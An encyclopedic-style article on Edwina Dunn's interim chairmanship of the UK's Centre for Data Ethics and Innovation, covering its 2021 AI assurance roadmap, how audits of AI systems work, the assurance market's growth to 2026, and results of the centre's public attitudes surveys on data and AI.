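# Edwina Dunn as interim chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and the UK's AI assurance agenda

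## Edwina Dunn, the centre and the government strategies it served

Edwina Dunn is a British entrepreneur who co-founded dunnhumby, the data company behind Tesco's Clubcard loyalty scheme. From September 2021 until early 2023 she was interim chair of the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), an expert body on data and artificial intelligence (AI) that the UK government set up in 2018. In those sixteen months the centre published a roadmap for a market in AI assurance, which means evaluating whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the evidence to people deciding whether to rely on it. The centre also began a repeated survey of public attitudes to data and AI. Meanwhile, ministers dropped their plan to give the centre a basis in law and shifted its role from advising on policy towards carrying it out.

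Dunn chaired the board, but civil servants ran the centre, and most of its programme was in place before she took over. Any judgement of her time as interim chair has to take this into account.

### What the centre was for

The government announced the centre in the Autumn Budget of 2017 and consulted on its design the following year. In the consultation paper, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, ministers argued that ethics and economic growth support each other because people trust technology when organisations use data ethically, and that trust allows the technology to spread further. Dunn and Roger Taylor, the centre's first chair, both later made the same argument.

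According to its first strategy (CDEI, 2019), the centre's terms of reference gave it three jobs, which were to look ahead for risks, opportunities and gaps in regulation, to identify good practice in the use of data and AI, and to advise the government on what to do, including on changes to the law. It had no regulatory powers and relied for its influence on a promise that ministers would consider its recommendations and respond to them publicly. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) funded the centre, which was not a separate legal entity from the department.

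The board consisted of outside experts. The government named the first board in November 2018, and WiredGov's list of its members included Dunn, the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi and Dame Patricia Hodgson, a former chair of the communications regulator Ofcom. According to the CDEI's strategy, this board oversaw the centre's work and recommendations and was accountable for them. A separate executive team, with people from government, universities, charities and technology firms, did the research and wrote the reports. That team grew from 3 people in 2018 to 46 in 2021, according to the CDEI's *Two year review* (2021). The annual budget rose from £2.5 million in 2019/20 to £4.5 million in 2021/22.

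The centre's main early products were two long reviews that ministers had commissioned. The first, in February 2020, dealt with online targeting, the use of data about people to decide which messages and content they see. The second, in November 2020, dealt with bias in decisions that algorithms make or inform, in policing, local government, finance and recruitment. In the targeting review, the centre recommended that a regulator oversee social media platforms' targeting systems and have powers to audit their algorithms. The centre judged that the government then adopted the spirit of this recommendation in its draft Online Safety Bill.

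### From census tapes to Clubcard

Dunn came to this work from marketing. In an interview recorded in December 2019, Archives of IT's *Edwina Dunn OBE* (2020), she described joining the London office of CACI, an American software consultancy, in 1980. Her colleagues were combining census records from some 130 magnetic tapes into Acorn, a classification of residential neighbourhoods. A bank or shop could use it to guess, from addresses alone, what the people around a branch were like. At CACI she met the mathematician Clive Humby, whom she married. Humby wanted to analyse companies' own customer records, which were far more current than a census up to ten years old, and he resigned when CACI would not invest in the idea. The firm dismissed Dunn ten minutes later, saying that as his wife she would end up competing with it. The couple founded dunnhumby with £250,000 from a former colleague.

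Dunnhumby's breakthrough came in the mid-1990s, when Tesco was testing an early Clubcard in a handful of stores and had nobody who could analyse a record of every item in every basket. Dunnhumby did it by working with summaries and portions of the data instead of loading all of it at once. After three months the firm reported that customers who received a reward of one penny in the pound went on to spend more. Tesco took the card national in 1995. Retailers had previously known only how much of a product they sold, but the card showed Tesco which household had bought it, how often that household came back and what else it liked. Dunn credits the card with doubling Tesco's market share within three years, a claim she made to Archives of IT and repeated years later in Pinsent Masons' *Retailers don’t have good enough data to exploit AI*.

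Most of dunnhumby's revenue came from manufacturers such as Procter & Gamble and Unilever, which paid to study the Clubcard records, with names removed, to see who bought their brands. So Dunn had built a business on finding second uses for information about ordinary people, a practice that data ethics bodies spend much of their time on. Tesco completed its purchase of the company in 2011, when dunnhumby had about 1,500 staff in 25 countries.

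She and Humby took control of Starcount, another consumer data firm, in 2012, and in 2015 she launched The Female Lead, a charity that publicises women's achievements. She also sat on the Geospatial Commission, the government's expert committee on location data. According to her official biography, the UK government's *Edwina Dunn OBE*, she joined the CDEI board in November 2018 and became deputy chair in November 2020.

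### An interim chair, then another

Taylor left in mid-2021, at the end of a three-year term that had begun in July 2018. "This week I finish my term as Chair", he wrote on 30 June in *Reflections from Roger Taylor* (Taylor, 2021), a piece for techUK, the technology industry's trade association. Oliver Dowden, the Secretary of State at DCMS, thanked him in a letter dated 1 July, which the department published four days later. Although the end of his term is enough to explain his departure, the Spectator's gossip columnist Steerpike, in *Exams farce chief out at top data body*, linked it to his earlier resignation from the exams regulator Ofqual, whose grading algorithm had caused an outcry over A-level results in 2020.

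The centre seems to have had no chair for the next ten weeks, as the search for one was only beginning when Taylor left. As deputy chair, Dunn was the obvious senior figure over the summer, but the government gave her no title to match. On 10 September John Whittingdale, the minister for media and data, told Parliament that she would fill the post until the government found a permanent chair (Whittingdale, 2021, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*). He still referred to her as deputy chair in that announcement.

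The executive director ran the centre day to day. Felicity Burch held that post by June 2022, when she answered MPs' questions on the centre's behalf in *The Right to Privacy* (2022), a House of Commons evidence session on digital data.

A permanent chair almost certainly never succeeded Dunn. In her farewell post of 24 January 2023, *Reflections from the CDEI Advisory Board*, Dunn (2023) named Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning and existing board member, as her successor, also as interim chair and only until September. The board closed that month, and the CDEI's *Advisory Board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2022) still lists Lawrence as interim chair.

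### Two strategies and a change of job

Two government plans shaped the centre's work in these years. The earlier one, DCMS's *National Data Strategy* (September 2020), set out how the UK should get more economic and social value from data. It had four "pillars": sound data foundations, skills, availability and responsible use. It also had five "missions", or priorities for action, and most of the centre's tasks came from the first three.

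The first mission was to unlock the value of data across the economy, and the CDEI worked on this by designing ways for organisations to share data without losing control of it. The centre placed its work on AI assurance under the second mission, a "pro-growth and trusted data regime". The third concerned government's own use of data, on which the centre advised bodies such as Police Scotland and the Ministry of Defence. In the strategy, the government also promised better ways to make algorithmic decisions transparent and accountable, and techUK's *National Data Strategy released for consultation* noted that it planned to pursue some of these actions with the CDEI.

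The UK government published its *National AI Strategy* (2021) on 22 September 2021, twelve days after Dunn's appointment. The ten-year plan aimed to make Britain "a global AI superpower", with sections on skills, research and access to data. Ministers gave the centre a narrower task, committing to publish the CDEI's roadmap for AI assurance as a first step towards something like the audits and quality marks that other industries use. The centre also wrote an article for a magazine that accompanied the strategy, and later adapted it as *Enabling trustworthy innovation by assuring AI systems* (2021). In it, the centre said it would help the Office for AI, the government's AI policy unit, build assurance into a forthcoming white paper on regulation.

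The centre's role changed between the two strategies. Whittingdale announced on 10 September that it should concentrate on "current government priorities", and that its primary role would be "operationalising" the government's data and AI policy. Operationalising a principle means turning it into something an organisation can do. For example, the principle "be transparent" could become a standard form on which a council describes its algorithm, and a duty to publish the form. In the same statement, Whittingdale said that the centre no longer needed a basis in law for the time being.

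Two months before Whittingdale's statement, Taylor, the outgoing chair, had written in his foreword to the CDEI's review that the debate had moved on from choosing principles to how to "operationalise concepts like 'transparency' and 'accountability'", and the minister's statement contains nearly the same phrase. Taylor had also told the incoming board that policy in this field means nothing until somebody implements it. He and the minister agreed on this, and they had a decent case, because by 2021 there were dozens of published sets of AI principles that overlapped a great deal, and few organisations knew how to apply any of them.

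Whittingdale also addressed whose priorities the centre would serve. In 2019 the CDEI had drawn up nine questions for deciding what to work on, and the ninth was whether a project fitted the priorities of DCMS and the wider government. That question now came first. The board's role changed too. According to the CDEI's *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (2021), the members who joined Dunn in September 2021, among them the AI ethicist Rumman Chowdhury and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, were to give "hands-on support on our projects" and help shape the work programme. This was a much smaller role than that of the first board, which had provided oversight and accountability.

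### Dunn's own views

Dunn had spoken about the ethics of data well before she chaired a government body. Microsoft's *UK must only use personal data for greater good* (2016) reported that, at the opening of a Science Museum exhibition, she asked how insurers would treat someone whose shopping, exercise and health records had been combined. She wanted people to have much more control over personal data, and health data to be shared, but anonymously.

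By the end of 2019 she had lost some of that confidence in anonymity. She told Archives of IT that hiding people's identities or encrypting their data could no longer protect their privacy completely, so the government would have to lay down what companies may and may not do with data. She called Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data, a "good idea, done in completely the wrong way by breaking all the rules". She took a businesswoman's view of ethics, in that she did not object to targeting itself but stressed intentions and rules.

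Public trust is the common theme of her statements for the centre. In March 2021, as deputy chair, she commented on a poll about technology in the pandemic. Alsop (2021), in *Trustworthy data governance will unlock innovation, research suggests*, quoted her view that the country needed the right governance before it could benefit from what the technology offered. She also wrote for the trade magazine Computer Weekly in this period, and its contributor page, TechTarget's *Edwina Dunn*, still lists her as deputy chair.

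In her farewell post, Dunn named three priorities for her time as chair. She had wanted more attention to innovation in private firms alongside the centre's public sector work, access to better data for innovators, and diversity and inclusion in everything the centre did.

For Dunn, better data did not simply mean more data. In 2019 she complained that people now assumed all data was valuable, when much of it interested no one. She later told Pinsent Masons that most retailers lack the frequent, varied records that would make AI useful to them.

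Her position on diversity was less settled. In *How women can become more data savvy and break the gender bias*, an article from her time as interim chair, Dunn (2022) told businesswomen that data science is more accurate than personal memory and bias, and that analysing large numbers of customers gives an accurate picture of reality. The centre's own review had found clear evidence that algorithms can be biased, and also a chance to use data to counter bias. Her farewell post is closer to the review. In it, she singled out the centre's guidance on AI in recruitment, written with the industry's trade body, as a case where the technology might do great good but somebody has to limit the bias.

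### The transparency standard and the prize challenges

She particularly praised two other projects. One was the algorithmic transparency standard, which the centre developed with the Cabinet Office to give public bodies a common way to tell citizens which algorithmic tools they use and why. It grew out of the bias review. The reasoning was that the state owes people more of an explanation than companies do, because people who need a public service, unlike most customers, generally cannot go elsewhere if they dislike how their data is handled. Before settling the design, the centre and the research firm BritainThinks held discussions with members of the public about what kind of openness they would find meaningful. Dunn said some private organisations were considering copying the standard, but she did not name any.

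The prize challenges, which the centre ran with the US government, rewarded work on privacy-enhancing technologies, here meaning methods for computing on sensitive information without exposing it. Homomorphic encryption, for example, allows a computer to do calculations on data that stays encrypted, and synthetic data replaces real records with artificial ones that have similar statistical patterns. With such methods, a developer could train an AI model on, say, financial records while keeping the individuals in them private. SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for payments, and the American bank BNY Mellon took part in the centre's work on this. The work reflected a more hopeful view of privacy than Dunn had expressed three years earlier, when she said that encryption could no longer guarantee it. She left before the winners were announced.

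### How much of this was Dunn's doing

Little of the programme began with Dunn. In the UK government's *Letter from Secretary of State to Roger Taylor* (2021), Dowden listed the centre's three themes for the year as data sharing, responsible innovation in the public sector, and AI assurance. The three programmes that Dunn celebrated eighteen months later were similar: AI assurance, algorithmic transparency and responsible data access. The roadmap, the transparency standard and a guide to privacy-enhancing technologies were all under way by July 2021. The recruitment guidance and the work on self-driving vehicles were already among the centre's projects on the day she was appointed. The emphasis on inclusion also had a precedent. In CDEI's *Continuing to improve equity, diversity, inclusion* (2021), a post published that same day, staff called inclusion central to the centre's mission.

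By September 2021, however, she had sat on the board for almost three years, the last ten months as deputy chair. The board was then responsible for the centre's work, so she already shared responsibility with the other members for the programme that Taylor handed over.

Dunn's most likely personal contribution was the push towards private firms. It matches her background, it was the first priority she named, and banks and payment networks are very different from the police forces and local councils that had taken up much of the centre's time. However, the evidence for it is her own account, and the centre had private sector partners under Taylor too. Dunn said the board helped with the projects by introducing staff to useful contacts and giving feedback that was "sometimes fairly robust". Such help can change a project considerably without appearing in anything published. It is also roughly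 what you would expect from an interim chair whose minister had just fixed the centre's priorities, and who had told an interviewer in 2019 that she understood business and was "no expert on government or politics".

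## AI assurance and the 2021 roadmap

The centre published its roadmap for AI assurance on 8 December 2021, three months after Dunn's appointment. Staff had done much of the thinking before then. In April 2021, for example, *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (CDEI, 2021), the last of three blog posts on the subject, sorted assurance into two broad families. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (CDEI, 2021) is a short document for decision makers. A much longer extended version (CDEI, 2021) contains most of the reasoning and nearly all of the doubts.

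The centre used "ecosystem" to mean the firms that sell assurance, their customers, and the standards bodies, accreditors, regulators and researchers around them. It wanted the UK to have a thriving and effective one within five years, and thought the industry might be worth billions of pounds if it grew as cyber security had. In his foreword, Chris Philp, the technology minister, called assurance "a market-based complement to more formal regulation". Much of the political appeal was probably that private firms would do a large part of the checking.

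### Trust and trustworthiness

The roadmap is based on a distinction between trust, meaning whether people rely on a system, and trustworthiness, meaning whether the system deserves that reliance. An employer may rely on a recruitment tool that discriminates, which harms applicants and is an example of what the centre called misplaced trust. The employer may also lose the benefit of a tool that works well by refusing to use it, which is unjustified mistrust. Justified trust requires both that a system deserves trust and that people trust it.

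On this definition, more trust is not always better, because reliable evidence that a tool is bad ought to reduce its sales. The centre accepted this and wrote of helping people to "direct their trust or distrust accordingly", although its economic case relied almost entirely on trust increasing.

Justified trust in an AI system depends on solving two problems. The information problem is finding out, reliably and consistently, whether the system is trustworthy. The communication problem is giving other people that evidence in a form they can follow. Buyers and members of the public usually lack the access and expertise to check a system themselves. Assurance is the work of solving both problems on their behalf.

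### The five elements of an audit

The centre took its model of an assurance engagement from accounting, where it has five elements. The first is a relationship between three parties: a responsible party who is accountable for the thing being examined, a practitioner who examines it, and an assurance user who relies on the result. The other four are a subject matter that can be identified and measured consistently, criteria to measure it against, sufficient and appropriate evidence, and a conclusion.

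An invented example shows how these fit together. A software firm sells a tool that reads job applications and picks a shortlist, and a retailer is thinking of buying it. The software firm is the responsible party, an audit firm is the practitioner and the retailer is the assurance user. The subject matter is how the tool treats men and women. All three agree beforehand on the criterion that the tool must shortlist women at a rate at least 0.80 times the rate for men. The auditor gathers evidence by running the tool on applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. It shortlists 300 of the men (30%) and 210 of the women (21%). The rate for women is only 0.70 times the rate for men, so the auditor concludes that the tool fails.

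The figure of 0.80 is a rule of thumb from US employment regulation. The UK's Equality Act 2010 sets no such ratio, so a tool that scored 0.85 could still discriminate unlawfully.

The audit also does not establish why the gap exists or whether the people on the shortlist would do the job well. It covers sex but not age, ethnicity or disability, and the retailer's own applicants may differ from the auditor's sample. The sample included only 100 men and 100 women, so a gap of at least nine percentage points in either direction would occur by chance about one time in six, even if the tool treated the sexes alike.

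A bias audit like this is one of nine techniques that the centre described, which range from human judgement to mathematical proof. Impact assessments rely most on judgement, because people must anticipate harms that nobody can yet observe. The Canadian government requires its departments to complete one, a questionnaire with 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation. Formal verification, at the other end, is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement. It works only where someone can state the requirement exactly, and the centre noted that nobody can formally guarantee that a system's outputs are fair.

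Performance testing, which measures a system against set benchmarks, is close to the formal end. It can show that software meets its specification but not that the specification was sensible. The centre pointed out that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors, so it recommended combining techniques. A companion AI assurance guide for practitioners explained which techniques suit which subject matter. The government replaced it in 2024 with a refreshed *Introduction to AI assurance* (UK government).

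### Six priorities

The centre found the ingredients of a market in place but poorly connected, and it proposed work in six areas.

| Area | Gap in 2021 | Proposed step |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Buyers cared mostly about risks to their reputation | Developers and buyers learn which risks they answer for, and demand evidence on each |
| Market | New and fragmented, serving mainly developers | Government, regulators and companies shape a market that makes up for missing skills and weak incentives |
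| Standards | Many overlapping efforts, few of use to an auditor | Standards bodies agree on common measurements and on management standards |
| Professionalisation | No clear way to vouch for the people doing assurance | Professional and accreditation bodies work out routes together |
| Regulation | Only some regulators had turned their concerns about AI into requirements an auditor could check | Regulators across the economy do the same |
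| Independent research | Weak links between researchers and industry | Companies give researchers room to find risks and develop techniques |

The rest of the plan depends most on standards, because an auditor without an agreed standard can only give an opinion, as an adviser would. The centre distinguished standards that define terms, describe how an organisation manages its work, specify how to measure something, or set a pass mark. It wanted management and measurement standards first. People can agree on how to measure bias long before they agree on how much is acceptable, and the centre thought a universal standard of fairness very unlikely. In the recruitment example, dividing one shortlisting rate by the other is a measurement, and 0.80 is a pass mark that could reasonably differ between settings.

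Professionalisation also involves two levels of checking. Certifiers assess products, processes or people, and accreditation bodies assess the certifiers, which the centre called "checking the checkers". The centre's model for independent research was cyber security, where companies invite outsiders to report flaws and sometimes pay them.

The centre could not require any of this. It offered to publish guidance, advise regulators and bring people together, including in an accreditation forum with the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), the computing institute BCS and the accountants' professional body.

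### Would evidence lead to adoption?

The economic case for AI assurance has four premises: a lack of trust holds back the use of AI, reliable evidence would build that trust, independent firms can supply the evidence, and a market will reward them for supplying it honestly.

The centre's evidence on adoption was thin. It reported that over a fifth of organisations that planned to introduce AI named uncertainty about regulation and legal responsibility as a barrier. This figure excludes organisations with no such plans, and uncertainty about the law is different from distrust of the technology. It seems to come from a survey of 965 businesses that the polling firm Ipsos MORI carried out between March and May 2021, described in *New research reveals the most pressing opportunities and barriers to trustworthy innovation* (CDEI). The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarising the centre's results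 in *UK stocktake AI developments*, reported that businesses not using AI saw limited benefit in it, which was one of the clearest barriers to adoption, and that over three quarters of them had no plans to invest. Assurance might have helped firms that saw little benefit because they doubted that AI would work, as some may have, but it would not have persuaded firms that had no use for AI.

Assurance also has to inform people who will not read the evidence themselves. The centre cited the philosopher Onora O'Neill's lectures on trust, and the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform's *Assurance ecosystem* quotes her as writing that "active checking of information is pretty hard for many of us". Focus groups with 35 members of the public, held for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which took over the centre in 2023, supported her point. In *Assuring a Responsible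 Future for AI* (DSIT, 2024), the department reported that people judged technology by shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a quality mark. They also cared as much about who did the checking as about how it was done, and would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive.

This supports the centre's view that independence matters, but it also means that a quality mark can raise trust whether or not the audit behind it was good. The centre warned of certificates that aren't based on any standard, and of explanations that reassure people without informing them. Evidence therefore produces justified trust only if someone competent checks it on the public's behalf.

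### Can independent auditors do the job, and will anyone pay them to?

Auditors need access to companies' models and data, but the centre admitted that companies might refuse it for fear of losing trade secrets. DSIT found the same obstacle three years later, and thought it might help to explain why AI developers, who can see inside their own systems, were the largest group of assurance suppliers in the UK.

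Technical remedies include secure environments in which an outsider can test a model without taking a copy of it. The government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the privacy technology organisation OpenMined have piloted such environments for evaluating AI, according to DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Outside assurance looks practicable when a system's owner cooperates. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes early trials of an assurance framework on only two systems, a company's document-tagging tool and a government agency's system for allocating housing resources.

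There is less agreement on what to do with the access. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a paper from two research and advocacy organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, draws on interviews with 15 professionals and experts. Most agreed that assurance should test claims about AI systems, but they described such different ways of doing so that the researchers found "no coherent set of activities" under the name. Some of the tools on sale are also poor. DSIT cited a World Privacy Forum study in which 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or used measures that could cause harm.

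The case for a market in AI assurance is weakest on whether the audits would be honest. The centre acknowledged that companies could commission only the audits likely to flatter them, which it called ethics washing, and that their commercial interests conflict with reliable assurance. It also cited two failures in older industries. Volkswagen deceived its examiners by programming cars to give false emissions figures under test. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the examiners themselves failed when credit rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that turned out to be nearly worthless. The issuers of those securities paid for the ratings, much as a software firm might pay for an audit of its own product.

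The centre replied that such cases are the exception in a well-functioning ecosystem, if people stay vigilant. This is only partly convincing, because the rating agencies were long-established firms in a mature market. The centre's more practical answers were independent auditors, accreditation, and clear requirements that companies are held accountable for meeting. These are sensible, but most depend on an authority outside the market. The centre's argument is better read as a case for an assurance market supervised by regulators than for one that replaces regulation.

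An auditor's independence depends partly on who hires and pays it. Groves and colleagues use "third party" only for reviewers who have no contract with the organisation under review, and they class an auditor the organisation hires as a second party. By that definition, much of what the government calls third-party assurance is second-party. If the software firm in the recruitment example pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the firm happy. If the retailer pays, that pressure is weaker, but the auditor still needs the software firm's cooperation to examine the tool. In some other industries, a government or similar body appoints the auditor, which deals with the problem more directly.

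Groves and colleagues also thought deregulation threatened demand for assurance, because it would remove compliance as a motive for buying it. Laws such as the EU's AI Act and New York City's rule requiring bias audits of hiring algorithms had created customers. Without such laws, companies would buy assurance for commercial reasons, such as protecting their reputation, the motive the centre had linked to ethics washing.

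A better commercial argument is that insurers and investors lose money if an audit is wrong, so they have good reason to want an honest one. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), investors now require assurance evidence before investing, and insurers consider it when deciding on cover. TechUK represents companies that sell assurance and gave no figures, so it is hard to know how common this is.

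### Five years later

The centre hoped for a thriving and effective assurance ecosystem within five years, a period that ends on 8 December 2026. There is some evidence that the ecosystem is thriving, but very little that it is effective. The UK now has a sizeable assurance industry, but customers still have no dependable way to tell good assurance from bad.

Within a year, *Industry temperature check* (CDEI, 2022), published while Dunn was still chair, identified barriers to AI assurance. It drew on ministerial roundtables, a symposium, interviews and an online survey with only 41 respondents. A lack of knowledge and skills was a high-priority barrier in all three sectors it examined: recruitment, finance and self-driving vehicles. Lack of demand was also a high-priority barrier in recruitment and self-driving vehicles. Recruitment firms often assumed that a tool's supplier had already checked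 it, and many did not know that they might have to monitor it themselves. Firms in several sectors hesitated to pay for assurance that future regulation might make irrelevant, and many wanted some form of accreditation to help them judge providers.

The centre responded mainly by providing information. In *From Roadmap to Reality* (CDEI, 2022), it announced a collection of case studies with techUK to show good practice. This was a reasonable response to a lack of knowledge about assurance techniques, but it could do little about uncertain regulation or weak demand.

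DSIT's 2024 study, the first proper estimate of the market, counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance, which had about 12,572 employees and added £1.01 billion to the economy. The market was larger relative to the economy than those in the US, Germany or France. Only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance. Another 225 were AI developers, 182 had wider businesses, and 33 used AI and did assurance in-house. An earlier government study had found 17 specialists, so that part of the market had probably grown quickly, although a different counting method could explain some of the increase.

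The same study found little change on the demand side since 2021, with most customers still buying assurance to protect their reputations. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders, only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing UK regulations. While 98% knew of risk assessments, 62% knew of bias audits and 35% knew of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults.

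In its 2025 roadmap, DSIT called the quality of goods and services on the AI assurance market "currently unclear" and said that third-party firms made up a relatively small part of the market. The department considered certifying assurance processes and accrediting assurance firms, but judged the market too immature for either to deliver its full benefits. It argued that certifying a process too early might suggest a consensus that did not exist. It chose to build a profession first, beginning with a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that auditors need from clients. It also promised an £11 million innovation fund.

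In 2024 DSIT expected the AI assurance market to reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at its recent rate. The 2025 forecast was £18.8 billion, on the condition that the UK removes barriers to the adoption of AI. Both forecasts start from the same estimate for 2024, and the higher one requires growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. Cyber security, the centre's chosen comparison, is still a much larger industry. According to the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026), it employs 69,600 people, more than five times as many as DSIT counted in AI assurance, and has revenue of £14.7 billion.

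Standards have made the clearest progress. The international management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, was still a draft when the centre recommended prioritising such a standard, and companies can now seek certification against it. After the 2025 roadmap, UKAS was still developing its accreditation for the bodies that issue those certificates. On measurement, Horton (2026) reported in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* that the government gave the National Physical Laboratory £10.5 million for a centre to develop practical tools for assessing AI risks. The contract notice on Find a Tender (2026), the government's procurement site, gives the same sum before tax. The sum is nearly all the money announced for the innovation fund, so assurance firms may receive little from the fund unless the money reaches them through the laboratory.

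Buyers in defence and security have strong reasons to want systems that work. Yet *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) found that various factors still limited the supply of assurance and the demand for it in that sector.

In June 2026 the government launched the consortium to build the profession, chaired by BCS. It also added £100 million to a scheme that helps businesses adopt AI, with some of the money for assurance support, according to the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. The consortium includes much the same kinds of organisation as the accreditation forum the centre proposed in 2021. techUK's *One year on* (2026), prepared for a conference that September, reported that work on the code, the skills framework and the information map was under way. Its market figures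 were still for 2024. The industry had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to set standards.

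## What the public attitudes surveys measured and found

The economic case for AI assurance depends on public trust. In November 2021, two months after Dunn became interim chair, the centre began measuring that trust with a survey, Public Attitudes to Data and AI. In *Monitoring how public attitudes towards data and AI vary over time*, Spiro and Clarke (2022) announced the results of the first round, or wave, in March 2022 and promised more at regular intervals.

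The second wave followed that November. In her foreword to the CDEI's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2022), Dunn called low public trust a barrier to innovation. She argued that people who distrust a data-sharing scheme may stay out of it, so the data will not represent them and systems built on that data may treat them unfairly. The CDEI published a supplement on the rules for digital technology, *Public attitudes to digital regulation* (2023), two weeks before her farewell post.

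The surveys offer some evidence that independent checking reassures people, but none tested AI assurance itself. People mostly judged what an organisation would do with their data by whether they already trusted it.

### Four kinds of question

The centre measured four things that sound alike, so the results are easy to misread. It asked how comfortable people were giving personal information for a particular purpose, and whether they trusted various organisations, both in general and with data. It had them choose between scenarios to measure their willingness to share data. It also asked what effect they expected AI to have, for example on society or jobs.

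For Wave 1, the polling firm Savanta surveyed about 4,250 adults online between 29 November and 20 December 2021, and telephoned 200 more who rarely used digital services or lacked confidence with them. The first report, the CDEI's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey* (2022), gives the online total as 4,257 and mentions seven respondents whose recorded age was 100. Later reports give 4,250, probably because the CDEI removed those seven.

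More people were comfortable with particular uses of their data than agreed that data use benefits society in general. In the online sample, 81% were comfortable giving personal data to the NHS to develop new treatments, 62% to the government to deliver public services, and 51% to companies to tailor their products. 40% agreed that collecting and analysing data is good for society, and 31% agreed that all groups benefit equally. About half said they knew little or nothing about how organisations collect and use data about them.

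Although 90% of respondents had heard of AI, only 13% thought they could explain it fully, and the share who actually could may be lower. The centre had included a made-up term, "neural turbines", to identify people who overestimate their knowledge, and respondents who were confident online were more likely than others to claim they understood the term.

Comfort with AI depended on the decision. Most people were comfortable with AI helping to rank search results (60%) or to decide whether a medical image called for a cancer referral (59%). For choosing job applicants, 45% were comfortable and 49% were not. For releasing prisoners early, the figures were 38% and 55%. Respondents had been told in the question that a human would interpret the AI's recommendation and that the AI's makers had designed it to reduce the risk of unfairness.

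### How the conjoint experiment worked

The centre measured willingness to share data with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between scenarios with randomly varied features. Each respondent saw six pairs of scenarios and, for each pair, picked the scenario in which they would be more willing to share their data. Every scenario specified an organisation, a type of data, whether the data identified the person, a purpose, and how strict the rules were. In one example pair, the NHS would use averaged data on age and gender to improve government policy under strict rules, while a bank would use identifiable location data to create new products under no rules. The experiment left out a few odd combinations, such as the police researching new health treatments.

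This produced about 25,500 choices, each between two scenarios. If an organisation's name made no difference, respondents would choose scenarios with that name about 50% of the time. They chose scenarios with the NHS 69% of the time, those with big technology companies 42%, and those with social media companies 36%. Because the computer varied the other features at random, NHS scenarios had much the same mix of data, purposes and rules as the rest, so the name must explain most of the difference.

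Respondents could not turn down both scenarios, so a score of 69% does not mean that 69% of people would give the NHS their data. The instructions stated that in reality respondents might share their data in both cases or in neither.

People also preferred strict rules to looser ones and tended to avoid scenarios with none. The purpose made little difference, except that targeted advertising put people off.

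People were mostly more willing to share data with organisations they trusted, but there were exceptions. In Wave 1, 60% of people trusted big technology companies to act in their best interest and 40% trusted the government. Yet naming a big technology company made people less willing to share, while naming the government had no effect. Local independent businesses came second to the NHS for general trust, but people had much less confidence in how these businesses handled data.

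### What changed in Wave 2

For Wave 2, Savanta questioned 4,320 adults online between 27 June and 18 July 2022, and another 200 by telephone. It excluded anyone who had taken part online in Wave 1.

Trust in the government fell from 40% to 33% in about seven months. Comfort with giving it data to deliver public services also fell, from 62% to 56%, while comfort with giving data to the NHS for new treatments rose slightly, to 83%. Trust in utility companies fell by more, from 61% to 46%. The CDEI linked that drop to two issues largely unrelated to data, the energy crisis and the mismanagement of sewage.

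Among adults who remembered a recent news story about data, the share who said it was mainly negative rose from 37% to 53%. However, only 40% of adults remembered any such story.

The centre replaced the conjoint experiment with a new one about safeguards. Its scenarios varied in whether the data identified people, what information was available about the data sharing, and who reviewed the sharing. People cared most about not being identifiable. They also preferred review by experts to review by members of the public, review by the organisation holding the data, or no review. This preference was stronger among people with little trust in institutions.

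The CDEI took this as a sign that people would rather delegate decisions about their data than manage their own privacy. That goes too far, because personal control was not one of the options. In a separate question about sharing data to check whether algorithms are fair, 60% said a tool for approving each request personally would make them more comfortable, and 54% said a group of independent experts would.

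In Wave 2, 69% of people said they would share their ethnicity so that someone could check a system for fairness, and 68% said they would share their gender. This result was directly useful for assurance because a bias audit usually requires data on who belongs to which group. Dunn wrote in her foreword that the centre would use these findings in its work helping organisations obtain such data.

### Attitudes to AI after 2022

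Dunn had left by the time of Wave 3, for which Savanta surveyed 4,225 people online in August 2023. Chatbots had become widely available in the meantime, and a third of the public used one at least monthly in their personal lives. The CDEI's report on the wave, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, concluded that people were becoming more pessimistic. Asked to rate AI's likely effect on society from 0 to 10, 25% gave a score of 3 or below, up from 20% the year before. Only 14% gave 8 or above.

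The apparent sharp recovery in Wave 4 may reflect a change in how DSIT classified answers. DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), based on 4,947 online interviews that summer, reported that 43% of people expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 33% a negative one. A footnote explained that it counted scores of 6 to 10 as positive and 0 to 4 as negative, whereas earlier reports had counted 8 to 10 as positive and 0 to 3 as negative. Someone who answered 6 in both years would have moved from neutral to positive without changing their mind.

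Questions that stayed the same are a better guide to the trend:

| Online respondents | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of AI | 90% | 89% | 95% | 96% |
| Could explain it at least partly | 63% | 56% | 66% | 71% |
| Expected a positive effect on healthcare | – | 57% | 51% | 52% |
| Expected a negative effect on job opportunities | – | 34% | 43% | 40% |
| Gave "scary" as their one word for AI | – | 9% | 12% | 14% |

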